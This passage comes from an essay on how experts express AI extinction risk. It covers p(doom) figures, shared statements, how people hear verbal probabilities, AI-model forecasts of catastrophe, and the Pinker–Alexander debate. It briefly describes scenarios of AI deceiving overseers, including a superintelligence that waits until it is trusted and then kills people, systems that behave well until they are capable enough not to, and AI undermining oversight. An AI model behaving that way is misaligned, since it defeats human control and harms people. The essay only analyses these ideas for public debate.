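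The engineer Jake Gold worries more about what listeners will assume. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), he argues that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic take it for an expert estimate like those epidemiologists made during the COVID-19 pandemic. But epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to compare, populations to study and well-tested biology, while Hubinger graduated in 2019 and works in a field with no record of predicting extinctions. Shendruk similarly argues that the speaker's reputation stands in for the missing data.

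Hinton, whose reputation is as good as anyone's, seems to agree with much of this. In September he told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but added, as Harford reports, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He had made a similar point slightly more bluntly to CNN, in an earlier remark about wild guesses.

Defenders of figures reply that the critics are asking for a measured frequency, such as the 2% of houses in a district that flood each year, while an estimate of AI risk is a degree of belief, or subjective probability. A lawyer who tells a client that they have a 70% chance of winning is giving this kind of probability. Nobody has run the same trial a hundred times, and the number means roughly that the lawyer would think a bet on winning fair at those odds. The number should still respond to evidence, going up if a new witness comes forward and down if the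 witness proves unreliable. An estimate of AI risk can likewise respond to the pace of progress, to how often safety methods fail in tests, and to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. So "no data" overstates the problem, though the data are indirect and people who see the same data differ about what to make of them.

Gold accepts most of this. He grants that subjective probabilities can be useful for comparing and updating beliefs, but objects to announcing them to people who will mistake them for measurements. I think that objection is the stronger half of the complaint, and Hubinger's case supports it. Hubinger clearly labeled his estimate as his own view by writing "I personally think", but CBS News left the label out of its headline.

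The Boeing comparison has the same weakness. If Boeing's head of safety said one in ten, the figure would presumably come from flight tests and known failure rates, so the comparison makes Hubinger's estimate sound firmer than it is. But passengers would hardly feel better if they learned that Boeing had no data and the figure was only a personal opinion.

### The same figure with different meanings

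According to Wright, Hubinger put the chance of existential risk from AI at around 80% in an earlier discussion on a research forum. That is consistent with "more than 10%", because 80% is more than 10%, existential risk covers more than extinction, and the ten-year limit excludes anything later. But a reader who saw both figures would probably think someone had made a mistake.

Critics have found the outcomes badly defined too. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, finds Marks's phrase "or similarly bad outcomes" grimly funny, because it is hard to think of anything comparable to human extinction. Benthall also complains that "AI" is too vague to name the source of the danger. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, credits Hubinger's "kill all humans" with at least being clear, since people often mean very different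 things by existential risk.

Even careful people change what an estimate means when they repeat it. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A year later the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that specialises in precise forecasts, cited the same estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens the deadline by about six years.

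Supporters of figures can point out that these errors are visible only because there was a defined number to check them against. If Amodei had said that things "could go badly", nobody would have noticed a misquotation. This is true, but it does little to help a reader who saw only the wrong version. A public message should probably never give the figure without the outcome and the deadline in the same sentence.

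### Judgements without numbers

People who call AI risk serious without giving a number are still judging how likely it is, since a harm with a one in a trillion chance isn't worth a warning. Gold's view that AI poses serious risks, and that people should warn the public without made-up probabilities, therefore still depends on a judgement of likelihood. Lambert calls it useless to estimate annihilation but makes a rough estimate in the same passage, putting the probability of complete extinction so low that "it isn't worth discussing", while thinking that AI-caused cyberattacks on critical infrastructure deserve debate. Sam Altman, whom Wright quotes, also gives a rough estimate when he says that the chance is above zero but that he has "never known how to put an exact number" on it.

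Shendruk argues that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as a deepfake scam that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly $1 million. The AI Incident Database, a public register, lists more than 1,600 incidents. The argument is reasonable if extinction is very unlikely, but it would be odd to call extinction a distraction if the chance were one in ten within a decade. The argument therefore depends on a low probability, and critics who make it would be easier to answer or agree with if they said how low.

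This reply is sound, but it shows only that everyone has an estimate, not that a message to the public should open with one. Harford's main objection is to opening with one, and I find it harder to answer. Harford retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would have been little use, because the planners hadn't asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, someone who hears "10%" doesn't learn what would go wrong or what would prevent it. Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to start serious conversations about regulation.

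Newport's essay shows the kind of conversation Harford might prefer. Newport doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but thinks one narrow class of them is dangerous: agents with hacking tools and few safety checks that run for days without supervision. Newport wants companies to stop making these agents more powerful, and a reader can agree or disagree with that without settling on a probability of extinction. A supporter of figures could answer that how hard to push for such a measure still depends on how likely the harm is, but the figure would then come second, after a description of the danger.

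### Forecasts that events can check

Harford notes that "set a deadline and wait" is not a wholly satisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone dies. If the prediction is right, nobody will be around to confirm it, and if people survive, that is little evidence about whether a single 10% forecast was accurate. Forecasters can partly get around this by also predicting smaller harms, which people would survive and could count.

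The most developed attempt is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute launched on 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon's post. Tetlock is the institute's chief scientist. The forecasters are AI models, and every week each one searches the web, reads what it finds, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

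Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the method. The institute takes the four models that score highest on a combined index of AI benchmarks, with no more than one from each model family, and publishes the median of their answers. At launch, the four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. A catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and an AI catastrophe is one whose proximate cause is AI. The table compares the models' answers from 10 September with those of the institute's panel of human experts, who answered similar questions in May and June.

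| Period | AI catastrophe, AI models | AI catastrophe, human experts | Catastrophe from any cause, AI models | Catastrophe from any cause, human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | not given | 0.04% | not given |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | not given |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

For the later dates, the models' estimates of the risk from AI were two to three times the experts'. Some of that gap may come from timing, since the experts' estimates were made before the Hugging Face hack and the models' after it. The models' estimates for 2050 also ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5, which Hubinger's employer makes) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median can also move quickly. Harford gives it as less than 5% for 2050, perhaps from a later run.

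Because the institute defines its outcomes, readers can compare its figures with Hubinger's even though the two questions differ. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it has also killed at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger must therefore also put the institute's 2050 event above 10%, compared with 6% from the models and 2% from the experts. The disagreement with Christiano is much larger. His 4% for the next year is 400 times the models' 0.01%. A loss of control need not kill a tenth of humanity, but even if only one in ten did, his estimate would still imply a risk 40 times the models' figure. Comparing "meaningful risk" with "cannot be ruled out" would not show how large these gaps are.

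AIRO also includes questions about harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misbehaving AI systems, at several levels of severity. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, and others are far lower. These are the forecasts that can be checked against events. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% probability scores 0.1² = 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does. One score means little, but over a few hundred questions a forecaster who habitually exaggerates ends up with a worse average than one who doesn't.

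This partly answers the complaint about reference classes, because forecasters can have a track record even though extinction has none. The institute reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark for the first time. The dashboard also links the large risks to short-run progress in AI capabilities, which can be measured. When the models assumed faster progress over the following six months than they expected, their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.7%. If progress is that fast, anyone who trusts these forecasts has a reason to be more worried and can say by how much.

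It is unclear how much a good record of forecasting small harms should increase trust in a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk. There is little evidence that people who forecast well over months also do so over decades, or for unprecedented events. Using AI models as forecasters may add another problem, because Kauk suspects that chatbots mostly repeat what people have written about p(doom), although AIRO's models look for fresh evidence each week. A forecaster could be right about every cyberattack and still be wrong about superintelligence if the worst danger comes from systems that behave well until they are capable enough to stop doing so. The launch run's shortest forecasts, which look six months ahead, can be checked in March 2027.

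## Objections that the shared claims say too little or too much

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would rather people examined experts' reasons than reports of what experts think, whether those are shared claims or probability figures. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they warn that superintelligence would kill everyone, so they consider a statement that loss of control "can't be ruled out" far too weak. Other critics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, think such statements already concede too much.

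### Disagreement as a warning sign

The book's website has a page answering the objection *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that experts disagree. Of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to compare the two sides' arguments and to treat any explanation of why experts disagree as an afterthought.

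They still think the disagreement is informative, because experts in a mature field don't normally disagree this much about how their own machines work. They think practically everyone on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that all-out nuclear war could well be a global catastrophe. On this view, AI researchers can't agree on the danger because their field is still at the stage of alchemy.

Scientific fields are usually safer while they are immature. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter couldn't have built a nuclear bomb, because that requires understanding how it works. But AI companies grow their systems through training and don't need to understand the result. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine that physicists could grow nuclear bombs the same way, and that two-thirds of the most decorated physicists warned that the bombs might give large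 numbers of distant civilians cancer while the rest called this ridiculous. Few people would take that disagreement as a reason to let engineers grow bigger bombs.

This is a good answer to anyone who finds the experts' disagreement reassuring. It gives less support to the book's own conclusion, and its authors acknowledge that disagreement doesn't establish their thesis. If nobody understands these systems well enough to agree about them, it is also hard to be sure that they would kill everyone. The Manhattan Project comparison is loose, because people would start a thermonuclear war on purpose. A closer parallel is Edward Teller's worry in 1942 that a bomb might accidentally ignite the atmosphere, which his colleagues ruled out by calculation. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI, which supports the claim that the field is immature.

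The advice to weigh the arguments has a practical problem. Hinton and LeCun both understand the arguments better than almost any voter or minister, yet they came to opposite conclusions. People who can't judge the arguments count experts because that is the best evidence they have. The book's website also provides such a count on its page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which cites a 2022 survey where 48% of 738 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

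### A mild statement and a mild response

The same page shows how much a shared claim can leave out. Every researcher quoted there signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, but their estimates of the probability of disaster differ widely. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind said in 2011 that the figure was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the statement, put his p(doom) above 80% in 2023, up from about 20% two years earlier. A reader of the 22-word statement would probably not have guessed that Hendrycks considered doom likely.

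In *The Problem*, MIRI's Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) quote the 2023 statement but go much further. They write that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They think this should prompt a rapid policy response, and that an aggressive enough one could avert the catastrophe.

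The word "priority" doesn't convey how drastic a response some signatories think is needed. Suppose three engineers inspect an apartment block, and two think it will probably collapse within the year while the third thinks it is sound. All three might sign a note saying the structure should be a priority for the owners. Tenants who read the note would expect some repairs, although two of the engineers think the tenants should move out.

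Yudkowsky and Soares don't much like probability figures either. They too worry that p(doom) makes people fatalistic, because it doesn't show whether a pessimist thinks the world can't prevent catastrophe or that it can but won't. They also complain that people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers "a bit like baseball cards".

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves use a number to make their most important point, that even a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field immediately. If so, it hardly matters for policy whether the true figure is 5% or 80%. But 5% was the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and researchers have not stopped working on AI. Many of them may not have thought through what 5% means, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect. They may also expect large benefits from AI, or doubt that a shutdown would work.

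### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, released a statement whose signatories asked for much more than making AI risk a priority. They called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in force until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

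Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry and Meghan, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Hinton among the first signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from left and right, and calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The blogger Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites a poll reported by the organisers, in which 64% agreed with the statement's demand and 5% supported the status quo.

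The demand was stronger than the one in 2023, but a person could sign it while believing less about extinction. The prohibition itself doesn't mention extinction, and the introduction lists it last, after concerns that start with "human economic obsolescence" and include the loss of freedom and dignity. Bannon and Hinton presumably had different concerns in mind. Their agreement on a specific policy is closer to the kind Sunstein mostly described than the 2023 statement was.

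The scientific condition also makes expert disagreement a reason to keep the ban, since there is no broad consensus as long as Hinton and LeCun disagree about safety. Supporters of this rule don't need to estimate p(doom), because the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to build superintelligence. The drawback is that, if LeCun is right, mistaken but stubborn experts could hold up a useful technology indefinitely.

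Asking for more made it harder to get the industry to sign. The heads of all three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement, and the newsletter *AI #14* credited that text to "what one could reasonably call 'everyone'". The 2025 organisers noted that many leading companies openly aim to build superintelligence within a decade and, in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, accused them of doing so without guardrails, oversight or broad public consent. Executives were never likely to sign that, and a prohibition would also require them to stop, whereas the 2023 statement committed them to nothing.

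Neither text seems to have slowed AI developers down. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, when the call for a prohibition came out.

The pseudonymous blogger segyges argues in *Against Doom and Pause AI* that AI is a risky science like others, and that campaigning for a complete ban is likely to be counterproductive because it makes other interventions harder to arrange. That could happen, but a call for a ban could also help smaller measures by making mandatory testing look moderate. Hinton has signed both statements, so backing the mild one evidently didn't make him unwilling to back the strong one.

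### Acting together without agreeing about doom

In complaining about mild statements, MIRI assumes that people need to share its alarm before they do anything useful. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he feared that AI could kill everyone. In September he set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and invited Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, to join its scientific advisory panel.

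Gowers had worried much more about climate change than about AI. He explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) that he accepted because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. With stakes this high, he wants as many people as possible thinking seriously about the question, and he agrees with Tsimerman that mathematicians have suitable training. Both men are acting on the claim that the question deserves serious work, without agreeing on an estimate of the risk.

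Tsimerman's case for the institute does use a number, but it is a guess at how much mathematicians could reduce the risk of extinction rather than a p(doom). If they could reduce it by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million (0.001 × about 8.2 billion people). Someone who puts the total risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% can both accept this calculation. Vasco Grilo can't, because he puts the risk over the next ten years at one in ten million, which is too small to be reduced by that much.

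Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that the shared work is small compared with the problem. Tsimerman himself thinks something like an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematics, especially in the short term. Gowers's example shows that a shared claim can draw able people into research, but it gives no reason to think the same claim could bring about a treaty.

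### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker thinks extinction scenarios don't belong among the world's priorities. He expressed scepticism about them in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that the people who worry about them start with a couple of assumptions and throw in "one dubious assumption after another". Long arguments do have this weakness. If ten independent assumptions are each 80% likely, the chance that all are true is only about 11%.

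Pinker criticizes one such chain in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). In *AI 2027*, a forecast that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander co-wrote in 2025, one ending has a superintelligence wait until people believe it is safe, then kill almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons and send drones after the survivors. Pinker compares this scenario with Alexander's estimates of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI wipes out humanity. He points out that those estimates make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

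Any story with that much detail is improbable. But the probability of extinction is the total over every route to it, including routes nobody has written down, so dismissing one lowers the total only slightly. And 11% is no reason to relax, since roughly that figure caused such alarm when Hubinger posted it.

The two men had been arguing since 20 September 2026, when Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" (Pinker, 2026). He apologised for any offence but stood by his view that most of the doomers' scenarios are preposterous. He argued that they rest on a crude idea of intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. Pinker sees an intelligent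 system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass humans. He thinks his case needs nothing more philosophical than that. He added that mental abilities tend to be correlated in rats, primates and birds, as they are in people, and that the AI models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

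Alexander then went through Pinker's predictions. He says Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would not overcome failures like GPT-3's inability to say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. GPT-4 could do this easily, and a later OpenAI model has solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

Alexander clearly has the stronger argument on the forecasts. His examples do less to weaken Pinker's point about observation, because a machine can solve a math problem without learning anything new about the world. Killing nearly everyone, by contrast, would require laboratories, trials and time. These requirements might slow a hostile AI or give people a chance to notice it, although the protection shrinks as companies and scientists let AI systems run more experiments.

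Pinker's quarrel with Alexander continued after Pinker's long essay of 23 November. Four days later he appeared on a podcast, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), whose topics included where "precise-sounding estimates" of extinction come from. The same day Robbins (2026) published *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that quotes Pinker's description of Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". Robbins's joke is that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. This slightly overstates their agreement, since by Robbins's own account Alexander sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research falls short. But if Robbins is even roughly right, two months of argument about probabilities and the nature of intelligence hid a good deal of agreement about policy, as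 supporters of shared claims would expect.

Pinker accepts that the dangers of AI are real, and the subtitle of his essay distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom". He might well sign a statement that safety research deserves more effort, as long as it didn't mention extinction.

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) goes further in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics and counts Pinker among the responsible ones, but he finds none of their arguments decisive. He concludes that they must allow that the worried side might be right, and he thinks this should "weigh heavily on collective decision making". He adds that the best sceptical arguments dispute how fast and how far AI will go, but not its direction. As an example of sceptics getting the speed wrong, he cites the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction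 from AI at 0.38%. They gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so in July 2025.

"They might be right" means nearly the same as "it can't be ruled out". Williams reaches that position as a sceptic, which is some evidence that a shared claim need not be a weaker version of what worried people believe.

### Present harms

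Some critics focus less on whether extinction is possible than on what people neglect while discussing it. On the day the Center for AI Safety published its 2023 statement, the philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan responded with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). They asked why the signatories had singled out extinction when the statement's own preamble recognised other serious, society-wide risks from AI. They also argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that extinction from AI did not belong beside pandemics and nuclear war. At the time, the COVID-19 pandemic was still going on, and Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat.

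A shared claim is badly suited to showing that a risk is urgent, because that requires saying roughly how likely the risk is and how soon it could happen, and the statement includes neither. Losing control of AI is among the most urgent problems if Christiano is right that there was a 4% chance of it within a year, and among the least urgent if Grilo is right. The Hugging Face hack has since made loss of control look more pressing than it did in May 2023, but it doesn't show that extinction is near.

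The argument has also become a matter of group loyalty. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a "nascent, identity-based conflict", exposed by the pause letter, between people worried about AI's existing effects and people worried about its future ones. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls thinking that the two fields were more or less the same until he learned that their members "despise each other". So when a statement leads with extinction, listeners may decide which side the speaker is on before they have considered the claim itself. A claim about independent testing and incident reporting, like two of Burnham's four points, might appeal to both groups, since those measures could catch discriminatory software as well as systems that evade control.

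The science writer Philip Ball thinks that arguing over numbers misses the point. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand. After Coxon resigned, reporters mostly assumed that the people making the technology must know best. Ball quotes Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". This criticism applies as much to shared claims as to Hubinger's 10%. Anyone who writes "most AI experts accept" has already decided who the experts are, usually the people who build AI. People who study what it does to workers, patients or defendants may have different priorities.

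In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander responds to the suspicion that AI companies invented fears about AI to sell products (Alexander, 2026). He cites the 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He also cites a record of a 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is strong evidence against the suspicion, but it doesn't answer Lazar and colleagues, because even sincere warnings can draw attention away from other subjects.

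### The facts in dispute

Several of these disputes depend on questions that evidence could answer. If Ball is right about who counts as an expert, the agreement behind the shared claims may be narrower than it sounds, so it matters how many researchers accept each claim and which researchers were asked. Yudkowsky and Soares think a 5% risk justifies a shutdown, while Gowers's uncertainty led him to an advisory panel. Someone has to work out what people commit to when they agree that the risk is serious but not on its probability.

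MIRI fears a mild response, and critics focused on present harms fear distraction. Both fears are predictions about how audiences will react, so researchers can test them. People who hear that experts agree may also assume that experts agree on the size of the risk, and the message would then mislead them even if it were entirely true.

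## Do experts agree that loss of control cannot be ruled out?

The phrase "loss of control cannot be ruled out" has several meanings, and experts agree on some of them much more than on others. A campaigner looking for a claim that nearly every expert accepts will probably choose this one, because it contains no number for opponents to attack and seems almost impossible to dispute.

### What the phrase commits an expert to

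Taken literally, "cannot be ruled out" is true of anything with a probability above zero, including an asteroid ending civilisation next year. LeCun, who puts the risk at "effectively zero", and Grilo, who puts it at one in ten million, can both accept the claim in this sense. Nearly all experts would accept it, but their agreement would give a minister no reason to act.

American intelligence agencies have used "cannot rule out" more narrowly. *Iran* (2007), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's assessment of the country's nuclear programme, defines the phrase as marking an "unlikely, improbable, or remote event" that is worth mentioning because of its consequences. The analysts judged with moderate-to-high confidence that Iran had not obtained enough fissile material for a nuclear weapon, but they could not rule out that it had acquired a weapon, or enough material for one,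 from abroad. They kept "might" and "may" for cases where they couldn't assess the likelihood, generally because information was missing or patchy.

An AI expert who followed this convention and said that loss of control "cannot be ruled out" would mean that it is unlikely but bad enough to deserve a warning. Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99%, would hardly agree that it is unlikely. "May" would probably suit many experts better. The latest International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as "unusually ambiguous", which is much closer to the agencies' definition of "may" than to their definition of "cannot rule out".

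Other writers mean something stronger, that loss of control is a live possibility. For example, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accepts that opinions on the probability vary, but argues that if companies build the human-level AI it describes, there are "difficult-to-dismiss scenarios" in which humanity's whole future is in danger. An expert who agrees must think the probability is high enough to affect what people do now. How high that is depends on the stakes, since the paper also argues that an improbable event can be as worrying as a probable one if it is severe enough. Because the argument assumes that companies build such systems, someone who doubts that anyone will do so soon could accept all of it and still put the risk for the coming decades very low.

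The public can misread what experts have agreed to. Suppose a pollster asks 100 experts whether anyone can rule out loss of control, and 97 say no. A newspaper then reports that 97% of experts think AI could escape human control. The report would be literally accurate even if all 97 put the chance at one in a million, but almost every reader would take it to mean that the experts are worried.

Even read literally, "cannot be ruled out" can lead people to act. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. They didn't need an agreed probability, because they treated their failure to show that the models were safe as reason enough for precautions.

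### How people hear "possible", "uncertain" and "could"

Psychologists have studied for decades how people interpret phrases like these, which they call verbal probabilities. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews this research. It cites an article on the language of intelligence analysis that lists "it cannot be ruled out" among phrases too indeterminate to be useful. "Not certain" is also vague. When researchers asked people to translate it into a number, the answers ranged from 5% to 70%.

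Teigen and his colleague Wibecke Brun found that such phrases, besides being vague, draw attention either to an outcome happening or to it not happening. "Possible" and "a chance" do the first, and "uncertain" and "doubtful" do the second. When people are asked why a tennis player has "a chance" of winning, they explain that she is strong and skilful, but when asked why it is "uncertain" that she will win, they talk about how good her opponent is.

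Whether a phrase suggests that something may happen or that it may not can change decisions, even when the probability stays the same. Teigen and Brun told participants about Marianne, a migraine patient considering a new and controversial treatment. Nearly everyone who read that there was "some possibility" it would help advised her to try it, but only a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help did so. People take both phrases to mean a probability of about 30% to 35%. Of the participants who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

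Two experts who both put the probability of loss of control at 5% can give the public opposite impressions if one calls it "very unlikely" and the other says it "cannot be ruled out". On the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "very unlikely" covers anything up to 10%. "Cannot be ruled out" contains a negation, but it denies that people can dismiss the outcome, so it probably draws attention to the possibility that loss of control will happen. This is a guess from the grammar and from the reasons people would be likely to give, not an experimental result. Negations may also make a phrase harder to interpret. *Verbal probabilities* reports that people's estimates for negatively worded expressions such as "unlikely" varied more, and matched official guidelines less well, than those for positive ones such as "likely".

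Many shared claims instead use "could", but researchers found that people used this word for the most extreme result that had occurred, and hardly to express a probability. They showed people test results for 100 batteries that had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and asked them to complete the sentence "A battery can last…". People chose 3.5 hours, although as few as 5% to 10% of the batteries had lasted that long. They also chose the highest values for what "could" happen or was "possible".

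People can take "unlikely" to mean that something won't happen at all. Given a forecast that the sea will rise by 50 to 90 centimetres, people choose 1 metre as an "improbable" rise, which is outside the forecast. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a similar result with exam grades. People thought an "improbable" grade was one that no student had ever received, rather than one that a few had.

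These experiments suggest that both wordings distort a small risk of a very bad outcome. "Loss of control is unlikely" can sound as if it will never happen, while "AI could escape human control" can lead people to imagine the worst version of it. Teigen finds that people use words like "possible" for rare outcomes but translate them into much larger probabilities, so listeners asked for a number may give one that is far too high. A speaker who means a 2% chance of a damaging but recoverable failure might leave listeners imagining a 40% chance of extinction. Nobody has run the battery experiment with AI catastrophes, though, and people may respond differently to a subject they have read about in the news.

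Listeners also adjust for tact. Doctors sometimes call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they believe it probably is, and patients often notice. Readers of a statement that dozens of governments negotiated could reasonably make the same adjustment and conclude that the experts are more worried than they admit. Others will take the words at face value, so the same sentence can alarm some readers and reassure others.

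Teigen advises phrasing an estimate in more than one way, so that the wording conveys both that the event might happen and that it might not. For AI, that might be "Loss of control cannot be ruled out, although some experts doubt that it will ever happen." When a message includes a number, the order also seems to matter. People who read "20% chance (unlikely)" gave more balanced answers than people who read "unlikely (20% chance)", who still tended to pick outcomes at or beyond the end of the range. This is modest evidence for putting the figure first when there is one worth giving.

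### What the International AI Safety Report supports

Supporters of shared claims often cite the International AI Safety Report because more than 100 experts contributed to it and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. But in its section on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that "expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly." They report that some experts "consider such scenarios implausible", while others consider them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" because they could be so severe.

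This is good evidence that experts take loss of control seriously enough to disagree about it, but not that they all accept it as a realistic possibility, because some call it implausible. According to Bengio and colleagues, some of these sceptics argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, and others that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. Someone who really means "never" might reject even the literal claim that loss of control cannot be ruled out.

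The report also doesn't estimate how large each camp is, so "some experts" could mean 5% of the field or 45%. Its long list of contributors doesn't show this either, because the report carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it. The senior advisers include both Hinton, who warns about extinction, and Narayanan, who thinks forecasts of extinction are no better than anyone else's hunches.

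The 2023 survey of AI authors partly fills this gap. Of those asked about control, 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from loss of control. Loss of control need not end that badly, so a consistent respondent would consider it at least as likely. That suggests a slim majority saw it as a real possibility, though the earlier doubts about who responds to such surveys and how carefully they think about their answers still apply. The agreement isn't universal. On the survey's broader question about AI, the 5th percentile answer was 0%, so roughly one respondent in 20, or more, must have answered zero.

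Experts may also mean different things by "loss of control." Bengio and colleagues' section on the subject is about active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine attempts to oversee them. They distinguish this from passive loss of control, in which people gradually come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer have real control. An expert who thinks a machine rebellion is absurd might find the passive kind quite likely. The statement "Most experts accept that people could lose control of AI" would be easier to defend if it covered both kinds, but many listeners would picture only a rebellion.

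### One "lack of consensus" and one "broad consensus"

The January 2025 edition of the report divided opinion into three groups instead of two. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage: "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and some see a risk of modest likelihood that deserves attention because of its severity. It concludes that experts currently lack a consensus on how likely loss of control is. More than 100 researchers and officials discussed the document in Singapore. Its purpose was to set out points of broad agreement about safety research, so Song, Xue and colleagues evidently looked for agreement on this question and didn't find it.

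The 2026 wording is a little less informative than the older one. It groups together everyone who thinks loss of control deserves attention, so a reader can no longer tell that some of them think it will probably happen. It also drops the time frame, "within the next several years".

Later in 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team proposed a treaty to stop anyone building superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they write that there is "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people intend, are a significant threat that people should address.

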